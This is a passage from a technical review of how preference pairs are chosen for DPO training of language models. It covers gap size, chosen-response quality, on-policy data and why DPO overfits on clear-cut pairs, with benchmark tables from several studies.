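$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse. Write $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ for the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with the truth. The part of the difference that lies along the true arrow is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, even if both are much worse than the student.

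The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' mistakes, which point in other directions. They do the most damage when they reinforce mistakes that the student already makes. Let $e_c$, $e_r$ and $e_0$ be the parts of the three arrows, each scaled to length 1, that are perpendicular to the truth. The theorem requires

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle > 0.$$

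The left-hand term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The term after the minus sign is noise, which becomes harmful when the student's mistakes resemble the chosen teacher's more than the rejected teacher's. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such pairs to improve the student.

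The same example shows that the guarantee is modest. The cosines with the truth are 0.81 for the student and 0.59 and 0.31 for the teachers, so the difference between the teachers points 0.28 units towards the truth. If the teachers' mistakes are unrelated, it also points about 1.25 units in other directions. The student improves at first because a small step in a new wrong direction barely lowers its cosine, while the step towards the truth raises it by more. By this arithmetic, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%, returns to 80% after twice as much movement as it took to reach the peak, and would eventually fall towards 57%, below both teachers. The theorem therefore specifies how long training may last.

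The proof also depends on the assumption that mistakes are unrelated. If the chosen teacher's mistakes had a cosine of more than about 0.25 with the student's, and the rejected teacher's had a cosine of zero, the pair would make this student worse. Language models that learned from similar text may well share mistakes, although mistakes common to both teachers largely cancel. The proof explains why weak pairs can help a stronger model but, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't predict the plateau at 0.55.

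### Worse rejected responses at Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues have since tested the idea on their own data while developing Olmo 3, a full-scale model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter development version on several preference datasets and scored each resulting model on nine benchmarks. The right-hand column again shows the average of all benchmarks except AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Average of nine | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of other eight |
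|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| Newer judge and newer generators | 55.4 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Size heuristic only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Size heuristic and judged pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 | 61.7 |

Updating the OLMo 2 recipe left the overall average score flat. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 12.3 points, but scores on the other eight benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7, so AlpacaEval 2 alone would make the new data look much better than it was. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better generators because the judge changed at the same time.

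The next two rows are cleaner evidence because the judge stayed the same and the changes only made the rejected responses worse. Adding weak models raised the average on the other eight benchmarks by 1.4 points but lowered AlpacaEval 2 by about three. Rejecting the worst response raised the average on those eight by another 0.9 points and recovered most of the AlpacaEval 2 loss. Together the two changes raised the overall average by 2.0 points. Ettinger and colleagues say the resulting pairs significantly outperform the OLMo 2 data. This is true of the overall average, but outside AlpacaEval 2 the advantage is only about 0.7 points.

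The size heuristic reached nearly the same average, but it scored much higher on MATH (79.1 against 72.6 for the best judged pairs) and lower on IFEval, where its 78.6 was below even the 83.2 of the model before DPO. The team combined the two sources because of this difference. The combination averaged 60.4, but most of its lead over the size heuristic alone comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 66.9, compared with 49.5 for the size heuristic and 53.6 for the judged pairs. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.0.

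For the Olmo 3 models that write out their reasoning, the team compared SFT and DPO on the same data. The model being trained started with an average of 70.3 on ten benchmarks. The model that wrote the chosen responses averaged 83.2, and the one that wrote the rejected responses averaged 35.1. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the trained model's average to 64.5, even though a much stronger model wrote them, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. DPO's gains were in mathematics and programming, including a rise from 58.8 to 66.3 on the 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult school competition, but the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

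The advantage also remained after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model that had gone through DPO averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one that went directly from SFT to reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run.

Liu and colleagues reused Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to train Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 specialised sub-networks, called experts. A balancing mechanism normally adjusts the router so that no expert goes unused. They switched this mechanism off during DPO to limit drift in the routing, since a change in routing could shift the probabilities that DPO compares, for reasons unrelated to the preferences. Good pairs are therefore not enough on every architecture. The finished model averaged 73.2 on the developers' benchmarks, ahead of 72.0 for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning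 model, but that score also reflects other stages of training and can't be credited to the pairs.

### Nine selection rules on the same prompts

The Olmo 3 team changed several things between rows. Melikidze and colleagues held more constant, using the same UltraFeedback prompts, pool of 30 models and starting model (again Tülu-3-8B-SFT) while varying the rule for choosing two responses. Besides the rules described in the previous section, they tried three from research on "dueling bandits", the problem of finding the best option through pairwise comparisons. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB are both designed to find strong responses.

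The table orders the rules by average judged gap on a five-point scale. The benchmark columns give the change in percentage points after DPO, and "Mean" averages the four. In a separate experiment, shown in the last column, the team trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model picks out good responses.

| Selection rule | Judged gap | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean | RewardBench 2 |
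|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | – | 75.8 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 8.3 | 50.6 | 29.0 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.3 | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Best of four against a random other | 0.9 | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Two at random | 1.0 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
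| Size heuristic | 1.6 | +5.5 | +4.7 | +13.0 | +31.6 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | +4.0 | +2.5 | +13.7 | +28.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | 2.8 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +14.3 | +25.9 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Best of 30 against the worst | 3.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 | +15.0 | +28.9 | +11.1 | +31.8 |

The original UltraFeedback pairs, with their 2023 responses, gave a mean gain of 3.7.

Every rule with a gap of 1.0 or less produced an average gain of under 5 points, and every rule with a gap of 1.6 or more produced one of over 11. The quality of the chosen responses doesn't explain this difference. MaxMinLCB's chosen responses scored 4.86 out of 5, among the highest of any rule, but its rejected responses scored 4.68 and the model barely improved. Random pairs and the size heuristic had chosen responses of nearly equal quality (4.52 and 4.55). Their rejected responses scored 3.56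 and 2.92, and their mean gains were 4.6 and 13.7 points.

AlpacaEval 2 exaggerates the differences between the pairing methods because its scores change several times more than those on the other tests. On GSM8K and IFEval, where programs can check the answers, the size heuristic and Double Reverse Thompson Sampling each gained about 5 points on average, against 2.6 for random pairs. That advantage is still clear, but much smaller than 8 or 9 points. Pairing the best of 30 responses with the worst gained only 0.3 points on those two tests.

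A further experiment kept Double Reverse Thompson Sampling as the rule but changed the pool of models. The mean gain was 1.7 points with only the 15 largest models, 7.3 with the 15 smallest, 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, and 11.2 with the full pool. The small gain from the largest models agrees with the Olmo 3 team's suspicion that its new generators were all too good. The same rule and full pool had given 12.7 in the main comparison, a difference of 1.5 points, so the team's 0.8-point threshold for a significant difference may be too low.

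Wide gaps also reduced the number of pairs needed. With DeltaUCB or Double Reverse Thompson Sampling, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

#### Other training methods and reward models

Much of the advantage seems to depend on DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model and adjusts for response length. With SimPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points on average, the size heuristic gained 14.5, and the "best of four against a random other" rule gained 18.1, the same as Double Reverse Thompson Sampling. With IPO, another DPO alternative, the size heuristic gained 9.8 points and random pairs 12.3. The team's own rules still reached their best results with far fewer pairs, but on a large dataset narrow gaps no longer hurt much. Geng and colleagues found that their weak pairs work with SimPO, raising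 the average from 57.2 to 62.4, but they did not use it to compare gaps of different sizes.

The size heuristic produced the worst reward models. It raised the RewardBench 2 score by 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs, and also came last on three other sets of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair contrasts the same two Qwen models. This is plausible because a reward model has to rank responses from many sources, and one trained only on these two could get nearly every training pair right by recognising which model wrote each response. DPO is less demanding, because the model only has to shift its own writing in a useful direction. The success of random pairs, which have narrow gaps but draw on all 30 models, also supports the explanation. But the team did not test it directly, for example by applying the size heuristic to several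 model families at once.

### Does the gap matter for reasoning?

In mathematics or programming, the obvious gap is between a right answer and a wrong one. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from that difference by training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, on solutions to up to 16,500 mathematics problems. Here too, pairs from weak models worked. Training Nemotron-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, without checking any answers, helped about as much as training it on pairs of right and wrong solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

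The team then kept the 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models, up to 49 billion parameters, for the chosen ones. A judge rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on several aspects of reasoning. The average gap in step coherence (whether each step follows from the last) grew from 0.96 to 2.08. As the gap widened, mathematics scores barely changed, but scores on science questions and programming rose steadily, even though every training problem was mathematical.

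Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had little left to gain in mathematics. It already solved 91% of a standard set of 500 competition problems, but only 12% of the programming tasks. They also argue that the wider gap in reasoning quality explains the gains elsewhere. Their experiment can't establish this, because the rejected model was fixed and so every wider gap also meant better chosen solutions. On general science questions, the 49-billion-parameter model is much stronger than the model being trained, and some of that strength may show in how it writes about mathematics.

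Selecting pairs by judged gap reduced the amount of training needed. On the harder mathematics tests, a model trained on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps scored within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable aspect to select on. Without a comparison against 5,000 random pairs, it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from the selection.

Surprisingly, training a model to prefer wrong answers to right ones can still improve its mathematics score. Lee and colleagues took solutions to 3,500 problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and built four preference datasets: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four raised the average mathematics score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and right over wrong raised it the most.

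The team concludes that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. A wrong solution can be better argued than a right one, but it is hard to see why that would be true on average in the reversed dataset. Some of the gain may instead have little to do with the gap, because training on another competent model's solutions may help regardless of which one is labelled "chosen". That would conflict with Geng and colleagues' controls, in which reversed labels lowered scores. The differences among the four datasets are at most 1.1 points, so the labels could have a modest effect alongside a general effect of training.

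## Is the widest gap the best one?

The widest gap is usually not the best one. The chosen response has to be clearly better than the rejected one, but in most experiments that widened the gap further, scores levelled off or fell. Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Some would improve the chosen responses, some would pick a moderately bad rejected response, and some would look for pairs that are hard for the model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the model being trained, the source of the responses and the kind of gap measured.

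### A better chosen response or a wider gap?

Replacing a chosen response with a better one widens the gap and also gives the model a better example to learn from. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model in many of the experiments described so far, on different pairings of these responses. Each score is an average of three runs, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

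| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
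| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 58.7 |

Improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from "high" to "worst" raised it by only 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. GSM8K and IFEval, the two tests whose answers a program can check, don't show this pattern. The better chosen response added 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval, while the worse rejected response added 1.4 on each.

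A second experiment isolates the gap better because the team kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.3 to 4.5 reward points raised AlpacaEval 2 by 0.8 points, and widening it from 1.9 to 3.5 raised it by 1.4. GSM8K scores fell slightly both times. When the team instead kept the gap roughly constant and improved the chosen responses, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points, GSM8K by 0.7 to 2.8 and IFEval by 1.9 to 3.1. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the size of the gap, over the range tested.

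However, even the narrow gaps in that experiment were already clear. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 1.3 means a reader would prefer the chosen response 79% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that widening an already clear gap adds little, which fits the levelling-off Geng and colleagues found.

#### Can a model surpass its chosen responses?

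Pan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones independently follow $\pi_r$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_c$. The trained model then reproduces the chosen responses and can't surpass them. The paper treats this as support for the view that chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve.

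But developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, according to the same paper, and at 0.1 the exponent is 10. Suppose that 50% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are correct, as are 50% of the rejected responses and 60% of the chosen ones. The optimal model is then correct 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The formula therefore predicts that DPO can make a trait far more common than it is in the chosen responses, as it did in the toy experiment with bold headings.

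#### The level of the model being trained

Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses stopped helping once they reached the level of the model being trained. If anything, their comparison favoured strong chosen responses, because they took the best result for each model that wrote chosen responses across all the smaller models it was paired with. The 72-billion-parameter model had six such pairings, while the 3-billion one had two.

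The results of Pan's team and Geng's team conflict partly because of the benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 is the main result for Pan's team but only one of 11 scores for Geng's. The experiments also differ in how much the model could learn from the chosen responses. SFT is a simple test of this, since imitating a response helps only if it contains something the model doesn't already do. For Pan's team, SFT on the best responses raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 35.8, nearly as much as DPO on the best and worst responses. For Geng's team, SFT on responses from weaker models lowered scores, so any gain from those responses had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

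Weak chosen responses can still work as well as strong ones. The pairs from Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's AlpacaEval 2 score by about 24 points, as much as Pan's best pairs did. They raised its GSM8K score by 7.4 points, compared with 3.6 for Pan's pairs. The Qwen pairs covered more than six times as many prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

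The results of Melikidze and colleagues are harder to reconcile with Pan's. With the same starting model and UltraFeedback prompts, training on their size-heuristic pairs improved the model about three times as much as training on random pairs, although the chosen responses were almost equally good. A likely reason is that many of the rejected responses in the random pairs were better than what an 8-billion-parameter model would write. Geng and colleagues suspect the same problem in the pairs of strong Qwen responses that made their model worse. If they are right, the rejected response should be worse than what the model being trained would usually write, not just worse than the chosen response. None of these experiments tests that condition separately.

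### How bad should the rejected response be?

Researchers usually build on-policy preference data by sampling several responses to each prompt from the model and pairing the best with the worst. More samples should give better chosen responses and wider gaps, but in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that taking too many can make the trained model worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with five samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

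To find out why, the team sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. The seven responses form 21 possible pairs, and the team trained four models on each. The table shows length-controlled win rates for the pairs in which the highest-scoring response was the chosen one. "Base" models had gone through only SFT on a public chat dataset.

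| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 deviation below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 deviation above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
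| 2 deviations above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Very narrow gaps gave the worst results on every model. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean, a choice that ranked first in all four columns. The exact position matters less than the title suggests. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, rejecting any response between the mean and two deviations below it worked equally well. On Mistral 7B Instruct, rejecting the lowest-scoring response gave a result only 0.7 points below that of the recommended choice.

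The team also tried responses closest to three and four deviations below the mean and found them no better than the lowest. This is unsurprising because the lowest of 200 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.7 deviations below the mean, so the response closest to three deviations is usually the lowest itself. Llama 3 8B Instruct therefore lost five points when the rejected response moved down by less than one more deviation. The worst of 200 responses is more likely to be an anomaly, such as a garbled or broken answer, and a model gains little from learning to avoid a failure it almost never produces. This seems a more likely cause of the drop than the slightly wider gap.

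The same grid supports Pan's team on chosen quality. Three of the pairs on Llama 3 8B Instruct had the same gap of two standard deviations, and the model scored higher as the chosen response improved. It reached 38.8% when the chosen response was at the mean, 43.7% when it was one standard deviation above, and 47.8% when it was two standard deviations above.

Xiao and colleagues turned this into a rule that takes less compute: reject the worst of five random samples and choose the best of all of them. With 400 samples, it reached 49.1%, seven points higher than pairing the best sample with the worst. The worst of five is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is further evidence that the two-deviation mark isn't special. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.1% before training and between 75.2% and 77.3% after, with no steady improvement as samples were added, so the advantage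 appears mainly in the judge's assessments.

#### Margins on a judge's scale

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also favours moderate gaps, but its responses came from a pool of 17 models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the responses from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on three equally large sets of pairs, with gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model trained on gaps of 2 or 3 scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained on gaps of 1 and 5.4 points higher than the one trained on gaps of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, those leads were 0.2 and 11.8 points. The ranking was the same with a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

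He and colleagues attribute the poor result of wide gaps to overfitting. Judging by the scores in the model pool, the trained model may have overfitted to the responses of one small model, Phi-3-mini, which averaged 3.6 while the other 16 models averaged between 5.5 and 7.1. Phi-3-mini probably wrote many of the rejected responses in pairs with a gap of 4 or more, so the trained model could lower its loss by avoiding Phi-3-mini's habits. Grouping pairs by gap also changes the mix of prompts in each group, because some prompts separate good models from bad ones much more than others do.

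Absolute quality again mattered more than the size of the gap. With the distribution of gaps held equal, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 did 9.4 points better than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. When the team added its rules one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, restricting the gap to moderate values raised the average by 0.5 points, and requiring higher absolute scores raised it by another 1.4.

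### Five margins in Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization is based on a game in which two models compete to write the response a judge prefers. In theory, it aims for a model that no rival beats more than half the time. The practical version runs DPO in rounds. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this version from the published description.

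In each round, the model writes five responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o writes a sixth. GPT-4o then scores all six from 0 to 6. A chosen response must score at least 5, and the rejected one must normally score at least 2 points lower. After DPO on these pairs, the updated model writes the responses for the next round. Later rounds also train on some older pairs.

Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five different settings for the minimum gap. They measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, which was also the judge. The model's win rate before training was 31.7%.

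| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 38.1 |

The win rates span only 2.4 points, which is too little to rank the settings with one run each. This is another test of gap size with chosen responses of nearly equal quality, and the result agrees with Pan's.

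The widest setting used only 1.2% as many pairs as the narrowest and did no worse. The model may learn more from each wide-gap pair, or a few thousand pairs of any kind may be enough for a gain of this size. Training on 1,815 random pairs from the first row would help settle this, but the study didn't test it.

Other training details had a larger effect than the gap. A separate run with the same minimum gap of 2, but different scripts and no cap on training steps, reached 43.9%, more than six points above its counterpart in the table. Leaving out GPT-4o's responses lowered that figure to 37.0%, which again suggests that good chosen responses matter. Always marking GPT-4o's response as chosen lowered it further, to 35.2%. That rule rejects the model's response even when it is the better one, and by the third round GPT-4o rated the model's responses slightly higher on average than its own.

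These differences depend heavily on the length adjustment. Without it, the full method won 41.8% of comparisons, the version without GPT-4o's responses 40.9%, and the version that always preferred them 42.0%. The full method also produced the longest responses, averaging 5,324 characters.

#### Replacing GPT-4o as the judge

Tsai and colleagues also tested whether the scores have to come from GPT-4o. Their results suggest that an open model can do the scoring, though the gains were smaller. In their main run, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 31.7% to 45.3% with GPT-4o's scores. With scores from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, it rose to 40.1%, a gain 62% as large. The older Mistral 7B Instruct rose from 6.8% to 18.4% with GPT-4o's scores and to 16.3% with those of Mistral Large, a gain 82% as large.

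It is uncertain how much GPT-4o's training scores add, because GPT-4o also judged the benchmark. A model trained on those scores may win because they were more accurate or because it learned to write responses that GPT-4o scores highly. Without the length adjustment, the two Llama runs almost tied, at 47.5% and 48.3%. When the opponent was an older version of GPT-4, the Llama model kept only 45% of its length-controlled gain, while the Mistral model kept all of it. The team did not record which model wrote the sixth response in the runs with open judges, so the judge may not be the only difference between the runs.

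### The case for small gaps

Researchers who recommend pairs with small gaps usually mean small implicit margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* keeps the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, on the grounds that the model still has to learn them. This reasoning follows from the DPO gradient, which shrinks as the margin grows. The paper reports better results from 10% of the data than other selection methods achieve.

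This advice is compatible with preferring wide judged gaps. The rice pair from the opening section had a judged gap of 6 and an implicit margin of 0.2, so both rules would select it. The invitation pair had a judged gap of 1 and an implicit margin of 2.0, so both would exclude it.

The rules do diverge on other pairs. The implicit margin can be small because the model has more to learn, but also because the two responses are equally good. Huang and colleagues therefore combine the two quantities in a score they call alignment potential:

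$$M = |\text{judged gap}| - |\text{implicit margin}|.$$

The rice pair scores 5.8 and the invitation pair scores −1.0. Two equally good invitations, whose judged gap and implicit margin are both zero, score 0, although a rule based on the implicit margin alone would rank them at the top.

The absolute values guard against a wrong label. Simple subtraction gave the mislabelled pair from the opening section a score of 11.7, but with absolute values the score is 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3. Strong disagreement between the reward model and the language model is therefore no longer treated as a strong reason to train on a pair.

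DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training, so the team used SimPO's version, which is the difference between the two responses' average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. This $\beta$ also sets the balance between the two parts of the score, so developers have to tune it. The judged gap decides the ranking when $\beta$ is close to zero, and the implicit margin decides it when $\beta$ is very large.

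Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B on the 40% of pairs with the highest combined scores, about 24,000. This beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also beat selecting by either score alone. Several other selection studies lack a comparison with an equally large random sample. Both tests are preference benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence about mathematics or factual accuracy.

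The team also proves that prioritising such pairs can speed up training. In a simplified setting where the true rewards are available, always training on the pair whose margin is furthest from its target takes less than half as many steps as picking pairs at random. Real reward models make mistakes, and these are likely to be more common among the pairs with the largest apparent distance, so the practical score needs its absolute values.

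#### When hard pairs are too hard

Other researchers warn against the pairs that a low-margin rule would pick. Deng and colleagues select pairs whose judged gaps and implicit margins are both large, and also report gains from a tenth of UltraFeedback. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some pairs are too hard for the model. They found that models learn pairs in a similar order across runs, that the hardest pairs make the trained model worse, and that larger models can cope with harder pairs. Leaving out the hardest pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16%.

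*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) suggests that the training method causes some of the harm. It proposes using DPO on the clear pairs and SFT on the chosen responses from the difficult ones, since a response can be worth imitating even when its difference from the rejected response is too subtle to learn from.

Whether low-margin pairs help probably depends on how reliable the labels are and how capable the model is. In most of the public datasets described earlier, a reward model disagreed with the label in 20–30% of pairs. A model that has learned anything useful will tend to assign low or negative margins to mislabelled pairs, so selecting low-margin pairs will also select mislabelled ones. With cleaner labels or a larger model, the model can learn from more of the difficult pairs.

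Another version of the small-gap argument concerns prompts. He et al. sampled responses from five models to each prompt and measured how much the scores varied. Training on low-variance prompts beat training on higher-variance ones by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. They suggest that low-variance prompts teach finer distinctions than obvious mistakes do. This fits their advice on moderate gaps, because a prompt with a variance of 1.5 can still supply two responses that differ by 2 or 3 points.

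### When the source matters more than the gap

A preference pair can make a model worse even when the chosen response is clearly better than the rejected one. In another experiment, He and colleagues paired responses from the model being trained with responses from other models, varying only whether the model's own responses were the chosen or the rejected ones. The scores are averages over Arena-Hard, WildBench (a set of difficult requests from real users) and LiveBench (a regularly updated test with checkable answers).

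| Pairs | Average of three |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.9 |
| Own responses on both sides | 29.4 |
| Own responses always chosen | 23.4 |
| Own responses always rejected | 15.9 |

In the last row, the chosen responses had high scores and the rejected ones had low scores, yet the model ended up worse than it started. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned to distinguish the two sources and to suppress its own way of writing.

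Pan and colleagues used a similar arrangement with the same starting model, pairing strong chosen responses from elsewhere with rejected responses from the model itself. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 37.6. But they generated new rejected responses as training progressed, so these always reflected how the model currently wrote. They also show mathematically that this form of DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses when $\beta$ is small. With a fixed dataset, DPO keeps pushing the model away from responses it wrote before training, even after it has stopped writing that way. This difference could explain why the two teams got opposite results, although they also used different prompts and chosen responses.

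A small share of on-policy responses can be enough to improve results. Pan and colleagues added the model's own rejected responses to a set of otherwise off-policy pairs. When these made up 10% of the data, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2. Widening the quality gap with the best chosen responses never raised AlpacaEval 2 by as much. When the chosen responses were poorer, adding the on-policy responses raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 1.9 points.

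## Why can training on clear-cut pairs overfit?

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, so training can keep strengthening a preference long after the model has learned it. The labels on clear-cut pairs are usually correct, so the main risk is that the model moves too far from the reference model while fitting them.

### A margin with no upper limit

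If readers would prefer one response to another 95% of the time, the correct difference in reward (the margin) under the Bradley–Terry formula is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If the dataset had many independent labels for this pair, with 95% favouring the better response, the DPO loss would be lowest at that margin. But preference datasets normally contain one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.049 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6.

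Training raises a pair's margin more slowly as the margin grows, because the sigmoid that scales the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.047 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. If nothing else affected the pair's margin, going from 3 to 6 would take about 17 times as many steps as going from 0 to 3. But in a real model, all pairs share the same parameters, so training on other pairs can push the margin up much faster.

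Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed why DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model doesn't prevent this. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the rejected response against the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_r)}{\pi^*(y_c)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,(r_c - r_r)\Big).$$

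If the chosen response always wins, the Bradley–Terry formula requires an infinite difference in reward, and the right-hand side is zero for every value of β. The penalty therefore weakens as preferences become more certain, and disappears when the chosen response always wins.

A dataset can show unanimous preferences even when readers disagree. If 80% of readers prefer one response, three readers will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a toy experiment with three possible responses and one label for each pair. DPO gave the overall winner a probability of essentially 1 at every β they tried. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. They expect this second case to be much more common in real data, because many responses appear only once and so may never record a win.

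The older procedure, which trains a separate reward model, is less prone to this overfitting. Developers regularise the reward model to keep its scores finite, so the penalty on the language model remains effective. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

### Are wide gaps more at risk than narrow ones?

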